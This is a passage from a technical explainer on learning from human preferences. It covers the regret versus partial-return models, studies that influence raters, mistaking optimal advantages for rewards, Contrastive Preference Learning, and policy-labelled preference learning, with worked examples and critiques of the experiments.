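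Knox and colleagues did this with successor features, which record how often a policy is expected to encounter each feature of the map from a given state. Suppose a policy drives over five plain squares, two of them with coins, and then reaches the destination. With the true rewards, its return is −5 + 2 + 50 = 47. If the estimated reward for each plain square changes from −1 to −3, the program can recalculate the return as −15 + 2 + 50 = 37 without working out the route again. It can estimate V* and Q* by doing this for a collection of policies and taking the best result. The actual algorithm replaced the maximum with an average weighted heavily toward the best policies, because a smooth function is easier to optimise.

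To build the collection, Knox and colleagues drew reward functions at random and solved the map for each, stopping after 300 consecutive attempts produced nothing new. They then removed every policy that was also optimal under the true rewards, so that the program couldn't succeed just by being given a correct policy. This left 70 reward functions. Training was still unstable, with the loss falling, jumping up and falling again, so they kept the reward function with the lowest loss instead of the last one.

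For each learned reward function, they computed the best policy and scored its driving under the true rewards, on a scale where 0 matches random driving and 1 is optimal. They counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. They also split the 1,812 answers into equal parts and trained on each part separately, to see how the models did with less data.

With about 18 to 90 answers per training set, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always did, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. The difference in scores was statistically significant for training sets of about 36, 90, 180 and 360 answers (p between 0.003 and 0.043), but not for the smallest sets of about 18 (p = 0.076). Knox and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same rules. On those maps, the regret model did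 better at some training sizes and about the same at the others. With about 90 or 360 answers, the partial return model failed to produce near-optimal driving roughly twice as often as the regret model.

These results reflect two advantages of the regret model. It predicted people's answers better, and it avoids the problem that partial return has with added constants, which would hurt partial return even if people judged by rewards alone. That problem had a large effect when the researchers removed the clips that ended early. The regret model still scored 0.999, while partial return fell to −12.7, far below random driving. The better policies are therefore a good reason to use regret in this game, but weaker evidence about how people make their choices.

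### Changing how people choose

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and two colleagues asked whether researchers could change how people turn goals into choices, instead of treating it as fixed and trying to discover it. They taught people the rewards of a game, as before, and then tried three ways of getting them to follow a particular score more closely when choosing.

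The first was to display the score next to each clip. One group saw the partial return, and another saw the regret, described as an "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use these scores. This is more a test of how flexible people are than a practical method, since a developer who could calculate the scores would already know the reward function.

The second was training, in which people learned to calculate the score, practised on pairs of clips and received feedback. The regret group learned to compare the "biggest possible final score", meaning the reward so far plus the most the van could still earn. In the interface, each group was also asked directly which clip had the higher score of the kind they had learned. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips of a spaceship game with different rewards.

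The third experiment changed only the question. Control subjects answered "Which path do you prefer?" Some subjects instead had to say which path had better immediate outcomes, which was meant to encourage preferences based on partial return. Others had to say which path reflected better decision-making, which was meant to encourage preferences based on regret. A follow-up used a version of the delivery game with random events.

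The table gives the percentage of answers in which people preferred the clip with the better score, for the control group and for the group the researchers tried to influence. The numbers of people are listed with the influenced group first.

| Method | Intended score | People | Control | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
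| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying a score had a large effect, both toward regret and toward partial return. Training people to use partial return also had a large effect. Training people to use regret worked in the game they had trained on but not in a new one, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason. On a scale from 1 to 7, the regret group in the new game rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group, and rated their own ability to judge the score at 4.6, compared with 6.0. The new question moved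 people toward partial return by about ten points but had no clear effect for regret.

The people who received training also rated, out of 7, how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return in the original game, and 6.6 and 4.8 in the new game. This may be the most direct evidence that people find partial return a strange way to judge driving, even though they could follow the rule when told to.

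The extra instruction doesn't seem to have simply taught people the rewards better, because that should have improved the fit under both scores, and in general it didn't. The answers of each successfully influenced group fitted the intended score best. But the samples were small. The significance tests also treated each answer as a separate observation, although ten people supplied up to 50 answers each, so the effects are probably less certain than the p values suggest.

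Screening was also uneven. In the first training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the question experiment, they removed 33 of 60 and kept nine people per group because they couldn't find a tenth for the regret group in time. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in ways other than the instructions they received.

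The training experiments also show that bringing people's preferences closer to a model doesn't guarantee a better policy. After training on partial return, people followed it in about three quarters of their answers, yet the partial-return model learned comparatively poor rewards. The data contained few of the early-ending clips that partial return needs, and the model performed better when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added such pairs with computer-generated answers. In the spaceship game, training on regret produced no measurable shift in people's choices, but the regret model still learned good rewards from their answers more often than from the control group's.

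In these experiments, people chose differently depending on what was on the screen, even though the rewards stayed the same. These results make it hard to treat a person's preference between two clips as a fixed fact that a developer only has to record. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare collecting preferences to designing a survey, where the wording and layout affect the answers. They also suggest collecting answers under more than one rule, because each rule gives different information. For example, answers under one rule could show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers under another could show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

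### What the control groups add

The control groups matter as much as the influenced ones for whether people's preferences follow regret, because nobody was pushing them toward either score. In the display experiment's control group, regret matched 55.9% of answers and partial return matched 48.6%. But this control group was probably the sample from the 2022 study. Its two stages had 42 and 8 people, which adds up to the 50 in that study. Its second stage had 375 pairs, which equals the 1,812 answers minus the 1,437 that Knox and colleagues attribute to their first stage.

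If the samples do overlap, a more serious concern is that everyone in the display experiment, including the control group, saw the van's opportunity cost while practising, along with an explanation that it was the money lost by not taking the best route. They then answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" Both the practice and the wording of the question could have nudged people toward choosing by regret before they made their first choice.

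The later control groups help with this concern. Their members came from Prolific, another recruitment site, and answered the more neutral question of which path they preferred. In the training and question experiments on the original delivery game, the practice screens showed them only the "score so far", which is partial return. Regret still matched their answers better than partial return did, by about 15 percentage points in each experiment. In the spaceship game the gap was about 13 points. Each group had only nine or ten people, but regret did better in all of them.

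The results from these groups don't show whether people judge by full regret, because both clips in every pair started from the same state. V*(start) therefore cancels, and in a game without chance, regret ranks such clips exactly as the in-between score does. The results confirm that people consider what the van can still earn, but they provide no new evidence on whether people correct for an unlucky starting position, where the 2022 data departed most from regret.

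### Decisions or outcomes

The original delivery game also can't show whether people judge a decision by its quality or by its outcome. The game has no randomness, so a good decision always leads to the expected result, and deterministic regret equals general regret.

The follow-up uses random events to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the map. A van that enters one comes out of another, chosen at random, at no extra cost. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the van is far from the destination, because it will probably end up closer, but a bad one when the van is near it. A van can therefore make a good decision and end up in a bad place, or the reverse.

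In the control group of ten people, deterministic regret, which counts where the van actually landed, matched 67.8% of the answers, and general regret, which removes the effect of luck, matched 65.9%. In a group this small, a two-point gap isn't evidence for either account. The comparison did not include partial return.

Attempts to influence people's preferences gave confusing results. One group had to say which path reflected better decision-making, and general regret matched only 61.2% of their answers, fewer than in the control group, though not significantly. Another group had to say which path they would prefer to start with, a question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Deterministic regret matched 69.4% of their answers, slightly more than in the control group, but the only significant shift in likelihood was toward general regret, which the researchers had not intended.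 Perhaps the subjects understood the questions differently from the researchers.

Knox and colleagues had suspected that people can judge either way, and this experiment gives no reason to doubt it. There is therefore much less evidence from people for the general form of regret, which the identifiability proof relies on when outcomes are random, than for the simple idea that people consider what could happen after a clip ends.

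Both papers have other limits. They share several authors, and all their subjects judged short clips of small grid worlds whose rules and rewards they had just learned. People who compare a walking robot's movements or a chatbot's answers usually have no list of rewards and must decide for themselves what counts as good. They may also be much worse than these subjects at recognising the best available action. The delivery game was designed to make this difficult, but subjects could still see the whole map and trace a route.

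### Whether it matters who is driving

Neither study tested whether people consider who or what produced the behaviour. Knox and colleagues drew their clips from a list of all possible three-move sequences. The later training and question experiments used randomly chosen moves. Nobody told subjects that a particular driver had made the moves, and three moves reveal little about a driver's habits.

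The omission matters for behaviour-policy regret and for the score that Assmus and colleagues proposed, because both depend on how the actual driver would continue. The delivery data show that people care about the van's prospects, but Knox and colleagues measured those prospects only by V*, the return under perfect driving. A person who imagined a fairly competent driver would often have ranked the same squares in the same order, since being closer to the destination helps both drivers.

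A direct test would show people the same clips but give them different information about the driver. One group could first watch the van take efficient routes, and another could watch it wander. The groups might then differ in how much they cared about avoiding a difficult stretch of road that only a poor driver would get stuck in. If their answers differed in this or another way predictable from the driving they had watched, a score based only on V* and Q* would not fully capture how people judge.

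## What is learned when preferences follow regret

Most systems that learn from comparisons assume partial return, although people in the delivery-game studies judged partly by what could still happen after a clip ended. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what such a system learns if people judge by regret. They concluded that it learns the optimal advantage of each action, which its developers mistake for a reward function. Using the advantage as a reward does little harm in many tasks but a lot in some.

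In the same month, Hejna and colleagues published an algorithm designed to learn optimal advantages in the form of a policy's log-probabilities. W. Bradley Knox and Scott Niekum worked on both papers.

### One fit, two interpretations

The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step. If g(s,a) stands for that number, a single formula covers both:

P(1 over 2) = σ(Σg₁ − Σg₂).

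The function g that best fits people's choices is the reward r(s,a) if they judge by partial return, and Q*(s,a) − V*(s) if they judge by optimal-advantage regret. The loss is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the code which of the two the program has learned.

The robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. A step toward the goal has an optimal advantage of 0, while a step away has one of −2 because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it. A network fitted to regret-based choices will therefore give these steps values of about 0 and −2. A developer who assumes partial return will mistake those values for rewards, although the true reward is −1 for both steps.

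That developer would then run a reinforcement-learning algorithm to find the policy with the highest total g. Knox and colleagues describe a simpler method for anyone who accepts the regret model, which is to take the action with the highest g in each state. This greedy method needs no reward function or reinforcement learning, and it avoids the repeated estimates of V* and Q* that made the 2022 regret algorithm computationally demanding.

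A drawback of the greedy method is that an advantage function may not carry over as well as a reward function when the environment changes, as Knox and colleagues point out. If a bridge on the robot's route closes, −1 per step is still the right reward, but the learned advantage of driving toward the bridge is now wrong.

### Why an exact advantage works as a reward

Suppose first that the program has learned the optimal advantages without error and the developer uses them as rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one. The highest possible return from any state is therefore 0, which a policy gets by always taking a best action. Because this return is the same from every next state, the best action is the one with the highest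 immediate reward, which is also the best action under the true reward.

The discount factor γ has no effect here because the future value is 0 with or without discounting. This removes the problem that γ caused for single-step segments under partial return.

The mistaken reward can even make learning easier. Developers often use reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise wait a long time for useful feedback. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any function Φ. They singled out V* as an especially good choice for Φ.

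For the robot, with no discounting and 5 steps left to the goal, this choice changes the reward for a step forward to −1 + (−4) − (−5) = 0 and the reward for a step back to −1 + (−6) − (−5) = −2. These new rewards equal the optimal advantages. A developer who mistakes advantages for rewards therefore applies this shaping unknowingly, and the agent can learn from a single step what it would otherwise have to learn from whole routes.

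Knox and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, they first estimated the optimal advantages from 100,000 noiseless regret-based comparisons. Q-learning then needed less experience with these estimates as rewards than with the true reward (p < 0.00003). The published version of the paper (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) added the greedy method to the comparison, and it did better than every version that included reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning is still wasted effort here, even though the estimated advantages make it easier.

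The number of comparisons was unrealistic, even though the tasks were only small grids. One person would need more than 80 hours to make 100,000 comparisons at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured.

### When a small error changes the behaviour

A learned advantage is only an approximation, and the error that matters most is a constant added to every value of g. Comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal this constant, whether preferences follow regret or partial return.

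Suppose the fit adds 1.5 to each of the robot's values, so that a step toward the goal is worth 1.5 and a step away −0.5. The greedy method still sends the robot to the goal, because 1.5 is higher. But a robot trained to maximise the total gains 1 each time it steps back and then forward, so it can collect more by pacing forever than by finishing.

An error in the other direction can end a task that should continue. For example, a patrol robot might receive 0 for every step and −10 for driving into a pit, which ends the patrol. If the fit subtracts 0.5 from every value, an endless patrol totals minus infinity, while driving into the pit gives only −10.5. Reinforcement learning will then make the robot drive into the pit, while the greedy method keeps it on patrol.

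In both examples, the outcome depends on loops, meaning segments that start and end in the same state. If the best loop has a positive total, a policy that maximises the learned values will avoid ending the task. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will end it. Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that using the advantage as a reward would do worse than the greedy method when this bias pointed the wrong way, and at least as well when it pointed the right way. (The table that summarises the prediction has the two methods reversed, apparently by mistake, since it contradicts the reasoning beside it.)

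The prediction was tested on 90 grid worlds, each at most two squares wide and five high. In a third of them, the best policy never ended the task. Each world was run with every combination of 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, segments of one or two steps, and labels with or without noise, for 1,080 runs in total. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

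This explains when the mistake does harm, but doesn't allow a developer to avoid that harm. Knox and colleagues don't know what determines whether the best loop in a learned function will be positive or negative. A developer would have to check the sign after training, and would also need to know whether the task should end.

### Two ways to fix the constant

One fix is to subtract the highest g in each state from every g in that state, so that the best action has a g of exactly 0. In the same 90 grid worlds, this removed any difference between the two methods. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because a developer who is sure that people judge by regret can use the greedy method instead, and if people actually judge by partial return, the subtraction can change which policies are optimal.

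They prefer to add clips that end early, which was the 2022 study's remedy for partial return. These clips also help when people judge by regret. Suppose one clip shows the robot reaching its goal and then sitting there, while another shows it driving perfectly but ends before it arrives. Neither contains a mistake, so a person who judges by regret is indifferent between them. To match that indifference, the program has to give perfect driving a value of 0, the fixed value of sitting at the goal.

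On 30 random grid worlds with three-step segments, Knox and colleagues trained with and without such clips. Including them moved the highest g in each state closer to 0 at every training size (p < 10⁻⁷), though not all the way. Using the advantage as a reward worked poorly without these clips and much better with them, while the greedy method hardly changed. One figure caption attributes the improvement to the greedy method, but this looks like a labelling error. The main text and the appendix contradict it, and adding a constant to every action's value can't change which action has the highest value.

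Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why systems built on partial return work so well, even though partial return describes people's choices poorly. The explanation is plausible, especially for tasks of fixed length, where the constant doesn't matter. But a program made every choice in these experiments by following the regret model, with values computed from the true reward. In the delivery-game data, people seem to follow regret only roughly, and Knox and colleagues didn't test what a network learns from preferences that mix regret and partial return. They also warn against concluding that the partial-return model is safe to use, because a bias toward or against ending the task often remained even with the extra clips.

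### Learning the advantage as a policy

The greedy method is easy to use when a robot can only move in four directions. A robot arm can apply any combination of forces, so finding the action with the highest g is a hard problem in itself. Hejna and colleagues also object that a network trained to output advantages has no reason to output a valid set of them. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the optimal advantages in each state must satisfy

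Σ exp(A*(s,a)/α) = 1,

where the sum runs over all actions and becomes an integral when actions are continuous. Enforcing this on a large network with continuous actions is impractical.

Their algorithm, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), gets around both problems with the formula from the first section, α log π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s). The derivation has three steps:

1. Start with the regret model, in which a segment's score is the discounted sum of its optimal advantages, Σγ^t A*(s_t,a_t).
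2. Replace each A*(s_t,a_t) with α log π*(a_t|s_t).
3. Replace the unknown optimal policy π* with the policy π being trained, and fit π to people's choices.

The result, averaged over all pairs, is

loss = −log σ(Σγ^t α log π(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − Σγ^t α log π(a_t⁻|s_t⁻)),

with the plus sign for the preferred segment and the minus sign for the rejected one. The condition on the advantages now takes care of itself, because it only requires that the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, and every policy satisfies that. CPL trains only the policy, and when training ends the robot can draw its actions directly from π.

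Suppose a person compares two segments of two steps each, with γ = 1 and α = 1. The current policy gives the preferred segment's actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rejected segment's actions probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2.

| Segment | First action | Second action | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.20 |
| Rejected | 0.4 | 0.2 | −2.53 |

The difference is 1.32, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If training raises the first pair of probabilities to 0.8 and 0.7 and lowers the second to 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of the choice rises to 0.97 and the loss falls to 0.04. With a temperature of α = 0.1, the original difference shrinks to 0.13 and the model gives the choice a probability of 0.53. A lower temperature therefore requires a more decisive policy for the model to give the choice the same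 probability.

The word "contrastive" in CPL's name comes from methods that train networks by contrasting a positive example with negative ones. In CPL, the preferred segment is the positive example and the rejected segment is the negative one. When each segment is a single action and both start from the same state, CPL's formula reduces to the one used in DPO, the single-stage method for language models.

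### What the theory guarantees

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons from a person who follows the regret model. The argument is simplest for single-step segments. A policy that reproduces every choice probability must match every difference between optimal advantages, so its log-probabilities can differ from those of the optimal policy only by one constant, shared by all actions in all states. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1 under both policies, so this constant must be 0. For longer segments, the proof sums over the possible last actions to remove one step at a time.

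The constant that caused problems for learned rewards is therefore no longer free. Suppose a state has two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Adding 0.1 to both log-probabilities would give about 0.66 and 0.44, which add up to more than 1 and so can't be the action probabilities of any policy.

CPL always learns the optimal policy for some reward function, however few comparisons it is trained on. This is because any policy π that gives every action some probability is optimal, in the maximum-entropy sense, when the reward for each action is α log π(a|s). The same is true of a policy trained on random answers, so the result shows that the learned advantages are consistent with one another, but not that they reflect what the person wanted.

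The theorem about the person's goal relies on three strong assumptions: unlimited data, a policy network flexible enough to represent the answer, and choices that follow optimal-advantage regret. Hejna and colleagues add that the program must be given the rate at which the person discounts the future, which would be difficult to communicate in practice.

### Probability that drifts to unseen actions

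With a limited number of comparisons, very different policies can have the same loss, because lowering both sums in a pair by the same amount doesn't change it. In the two-step example, suppose the probability of the first preferred action falls from 0.6 to 0.06 and that of the first rejected action from 0.4 to 0.04. Both sums drop by 2.3, and the loss is still 0.24. But in each of those two states, the policy now takes actions that appear in neither segment, and that nobody has judged, about 95% of the time.

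This is the normal situation. A task with 10 states and 4 actions has 30 free probabilities, since the fourth in each state follows from the other three. With 20 comparisons, the loss depends on only 20 differences, so many policies fit the comparisons equally well. A robot arm has far more states and actions than comparisons could cover. The danger grows over a run because an unfamiliar action tends to lead to an unfamiliar state, where the comparisons constrain the policy even less.

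Hejna and colleagues deal with this by giving the rejected segment less weight. They multiply its sum by a factor λ between 0 and 1, an idea they adapted from earlier work by Gaon An and colleagues:

loss = −log σ(Σγ^t α log π(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − λ Σγ^t α log π(a_t⁻|s_t⁻)).

If both sums now fall by the same amount, the drop in the preferred segment's sum raises the loss by more than the drop in the rejected segment's sum lowers it. With λ = 0.5, the loss in the example rises from 0.66 under the original probabilities to 1.38 after the tenfold drop. Among policies that fit the choices equally well, training therefore favours those that keep their probability on actions in the data.

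The factor λ is a training device and doesn't describe how people choose. With λ = 0.5, the formula gives the preferred segment a 0.51 probability of winning, and it gives the other segment 0.13 if the two swap places. These probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.64. The guarantee of recovering the optimal policy applies to the loss without λ.

Training can also start from a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour, as Hejna and colleagues did with the segments from the comparisons. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and they suspect it helps most where unfamiliar actions are most harmful.

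### The original robot experiments

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or picking an object out of a bin. They trained a policy for each task until it succeeded about half the time and recorded 2,500 runs of it. They then cut segments of 64 steps from these runs.

The researchers labeled the comparisons without human raters. They trained an expert policy for each task until it succeeded every time, then used its action probabilities and Q-function to estimate each segment's regret. In each pair, they labeled the segment with lower regret as preferred. In the dense data sets, they compared every segment with every other, so 2,500 segments gave about 3.1 million pairs. In the sparse data sets, each segment appeared in only one comparison, so 20,000 segments gave 10,000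 pairs.

The main baseline was preference-based implicit Q-learning (P-IQL), which fits a reward to the comparisons under the partial-return model and then trains a policy on that reward. The training uses implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that works from recorded data without trying new actions. Because the labels followed regret, fitting them under the partial-return model was the mistake that Knox and colleagues had analysed, and P-IQL's "reward" was an estimate of the optimal advantage. Hejna and colleagues prove that an exact optimal advantage preserves the optimal policy in the maximum-entropy setting too. They argue that the labels should even have helped P-IQL, because the reward learned from them was heavily shaped.

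There were three other baselines:

- Supervised fine-tuning imitated all the segments first and then only the preferred ones.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that many developers use for language models, could try out its own behaviour in the simulator. This gave it 3.84 million extra steps of experience.
- A third baseline imitated only the best runs, which the researchers selected using the true reward.

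When the policies received exact positions and other measurements as input, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons, and did even better with dense ones. PPO had extra experience but didn't consistently beat CPL, and it was hard to tune. CPL also did better than policies trained to imitate the best runs, so it had learned to improve on the behaviour in its data.

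CPL's advantage over P-IQL was smaller when the policies had to work from camera images. CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth with dense comparisons, but the two were about equal on most tasks with sparse ones. P-IQL improved a lot with images, perhaps because shifting them slightly at random during training made its value estimates more reliable. CPL still trained faster on the same graphics card, in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

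With a fixed set of 5,000 segments, CPL improved on all but one task as the number of comparisons per segment increased, while P-IQL changed less and sometimes got worse. Dense comparisons take no human time when a program computes the labels, but a person labeling 3.1 million comparisons at four seconds each would need about 3,400 hours.

The test conditions also suited CPL in a more basic way, because the labels came from the preference model that CPL assumes. The results show that an algorithm without reinforcement learning can compete on long robot tasks when that model is correct, but they are weak evidence of how well it performs when people judge in some other way. The researchers ran only three or four repetitions per condition. They also reported the best stretch of each training run, which makes all the success rates somewhat higher than a developer should expect. Later studies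 reran CPL in new conditions, with mixed results.

### A small test with human answers

Hejna and colleagues also used human comparisons of two simulated walking robots. Changyeon Kim and colleagues had collected them to test their Preference Transformer, which learns a reward with a transformer network and then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning. Each "medium-expert" data set had 100 comparisons, and each "medium-replay" data set had 500.

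This was too few for CPL. Hejna and colleagues first trained a separate model to predict which of two segments the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. This model compares whole segments and doesn't score individual actions, so it isn't a reward function. Still, most of the labels CPL learned from were the model's predictions of the person's preferences. In the table, higher scores are better, and 100 roughly matches an expert policy.

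| Robot and data | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly the best method on one data set, about as good as the best on another, and much worse than both other methods on a third. On the fourth, Hopper medium-replay, the other two methods' scores varied so much between runs that the ranking is unreliable.

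Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker result was poor because the answers may not have followed regret. They had learned from Kim's team that a single person gave the answers according to rules planned in advance. This is possible, but nobody checked the answers against either preference model. The medium-replay data also differ from the other kind because they come from a policy at many stages of training. This matters for the later criticism that CPL treats all behaviour as if an optimal policy had produced it.

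### The same score in 2026

Researchers have continued to build on CPL's score. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, use it to train robots that should be both effective and safe. For each pair of segments, their data record which one a person preferred for its performance and whether each segment was safe. They use the version of the formula with a reference policy, so a segment's preference score is

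Σγ^t α log [π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)].

The PRESA (Preference and Safety Alignment) algorithm fits this score to the preferences with the same logistic loss as CPL. For the safety labels, it uses a score of the same form, with scale β in place of α. It subtracts the average score in the data from each segment's score, and penalises the policy when a safe segment scores below that average or an unsafe one scores above it.

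Suppose β = 1 and γ = 1, and the trained policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to take one action in a two-step segment and equally likely to take the other. The segment scores 0.69. If the average is 0.2, the difference is 0.49, which the logistic function converts to 0.62. Before any weighting, the segment adds 0.38 to the safety loss if a person marked it safe and 0.62 if they marked it unsafe. PRESA constrains the safety loss to be low and searches for the policy that best fits the preferences under that constraint. Gong and colleagues report that it learned safe, high-reward policies from both computer-generated and human feedback, and that it outperformed methods with access to the true rewards and safety costs.

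This use extends the score beyond what the regret model justifies. The link between log-probabilities and optimal advantages supports the preference part of the algorithm. The safety part uses the same sum as a convenient measure of how strongly a policy favours a segment, and Gong and colleagues justify it with a theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, start from comparisons by many people who want different things but agree about what is dangerous. They model each person's reward as a personal reward minus a shared penalty K for every unsafe action. If K is large enough, everyone ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. For runs of 10 steps with personal rewards between −1 and 1 per step, K has to exceed 20, because the total personal rewards of two runs can differ by up to 20.

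A single reward function fitted to everyone's choices would learn the penalty, but also the tastes of whoever answered most often. In one test, most users wanted a simulated agent to stand still, and they supplied ten times as much data as those who wanted it to move fast. The learned reward ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour but overvalued standing still. Lin and Brown therefore learn a set of skills from the comparisons and train a second policy to combine them for a new task. One way they learn the skills is with CPL, including the factor λ. They report far fewer safety violations than when a policy maximises the new task's reward alone.

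Lin and Brown defend fitting a reward under the partial-return model when people judge by regret. They cite the result that the learned function approximates the optimal advantage and still leads to an equivalent optimal policy. This equivalence holds for the exact optimal advantage, but with a learned approximation it also depends on the constant and on whether the task can end early.

Neither paper's data set records which policy produced each segment. Gong and colleagues store pairs of segments with preferences and safety labels, and their reference policy is the same for every segment. Lin and Brown group the comparisons by user, which identifies who judged the behaviour but not which policy produced it. CPL's loss has no term for the policy that produced a segment, so identical segments receive the same score even if one came from a skilled policy and the other from an unskilled one.

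## Why it matters which policy produced the behaviour

Cho and colleagues (2025) argue that leaving out the policy that produced a segment, as CPL does, misleads the learner, because the same action can end well for one policy and badly for another. Their algorithm, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), stores a record of the acting policy with each segment. Their argument holds only for some ways of judging behaviour.

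### The argument

It has four steps:

1. Preference data usually come from many policies.
2. The optimal advantage doesn't depend on which of those policies acted.
3. When the same action ends well for one policy and badly for another, a program that knows nothing about the policies will put the difference down to chance in the environment.
4. The program then misjudges which states and actions are good, and learns a worse policy.

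Cho and colleagues call this confusion likelihood mismatch. The program attributes a difference in outcome to chance when it came from different behaviour policies (the policies that generated the segments). Chance does affect outcomes, which makes the confusion harder to avoid. A poor policy sometimes reaches a good state by luck, and an optimal one sometimes ends up in a bad state, so a single outcome is weak evidence of which policy produced it.

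Preference data often comes from many policies. Christiano and colleagues took their clips from the behaviour of a policy that kept improving, so even one training run mixes early mistakes with competent behaviour. For one of their data sets, Kim and colleagues collected answers from four language models. People who reuse recorded data often don't know which policy produced it.

### A shortcut and a flat road

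Cho and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states, s1 and s2. The optimal policy earns 20 from s1 and less from s2. A suboptimal policy earns 10 from s2 and less from s1, so its runs make s2 look like the better state.

Suppose s1 is the top of a steep shortcut and s2 is the start of a flat road. On the shortcut, the optimal policy brakes and earns 20, while the poor policy doesn't brake and earns 0. Both earn 10 on the flat road, and nothing depends on chance. Each clip shows a single action, the turn toward s1 or s2, and ends there.

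Now suppose the evaluator knows who is driving and judges each turn by what that driver will go on to earn. When the optimal policy drives in both clips, the evaluator prefers the turn toward s1, because 20 is more than 10. When the poor policy drives, the evaluator prefers s2, because 10 is more than 0. If a share q of the comparisons comes from the optimal policy, a share q of the answers favours s1. (With a gap of 10, the logistic curve allows an error only about once in 22,000 answers, so errors hardly matter here.)

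A learner without policy labels sees the same two clips every time and can give them only one score difference, d. Its average loss is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d),

which is lowest when σ(d) = q, or

d = log(q / (1 − q)).

At q = 0.3 this is log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, so the learner favours the flat road even though the shortcut is worth twice as much to anyone who brakes. If CPL fitted these answers exactly with a temperature of 1, its policy would turn toward the shortcut 30% of the time. At 0.1, the temperature that Cho and colleagues used, it would turn that way about once in 4,800 runs.

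At q = 0.7 the difference is +0.85, and the learner makes the right turn. What it learns about the road therefore depends on how much of the data each driver happened to supply. Data from a single poor driver would be even more harmful than a mixture, because with q = 0 every answer favours the flat road and the developer sees no contradiction that would reveal the problem.

### What a policy label adds

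A policy label records the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which in this example show that the poor driver doesn't brake on the slope. The learner can then score each turn by behaviour-policy regret, which compares the best possible return from the fork, 20, with the return the actual driver will get.

| Driver | Turns toward | Will earn | Behaviour-policy regret | Optimal-advantage regret |
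|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | s1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal | s2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Poor | s1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Poor | s2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Behaviour-policy regret ranks s1 higher for the optimal driver and s2 higher for the poor one, which matches the evaluator's choices. One set of rewards (20 for braking, 0 for not braking and 10 for the flat road) now explains every answer, whatever the value of q. A policy trained on those rewards takes the shortcut and brakes. Optimal-advantage regret gives both drivers the same scores, so it can't fit both kinds of answer.

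Labels also help to separate skill from luck. Suppose that on a second slope braking makes no difference, and 30% of drivers get down safely by luck and earn 20, while the rest earn 0. An evaluator who knows how each run ended will prefer the shortcut in 30% of comparisons, just as on the first slope with q = 0.3, so without labels the two slopes produce the same data. But the best decision differs, because the first slope is worth 20 to a driver who brakes, while the second is worth only 6 on average, less than the flat road. The learner can see from labels that only the optimal policy succeeds on the first slope, while both policies succeed equally often on the second.

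Kim and colleagues call this problem MDP indistinguishability. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of a task's states, actions, transitions and rewards.

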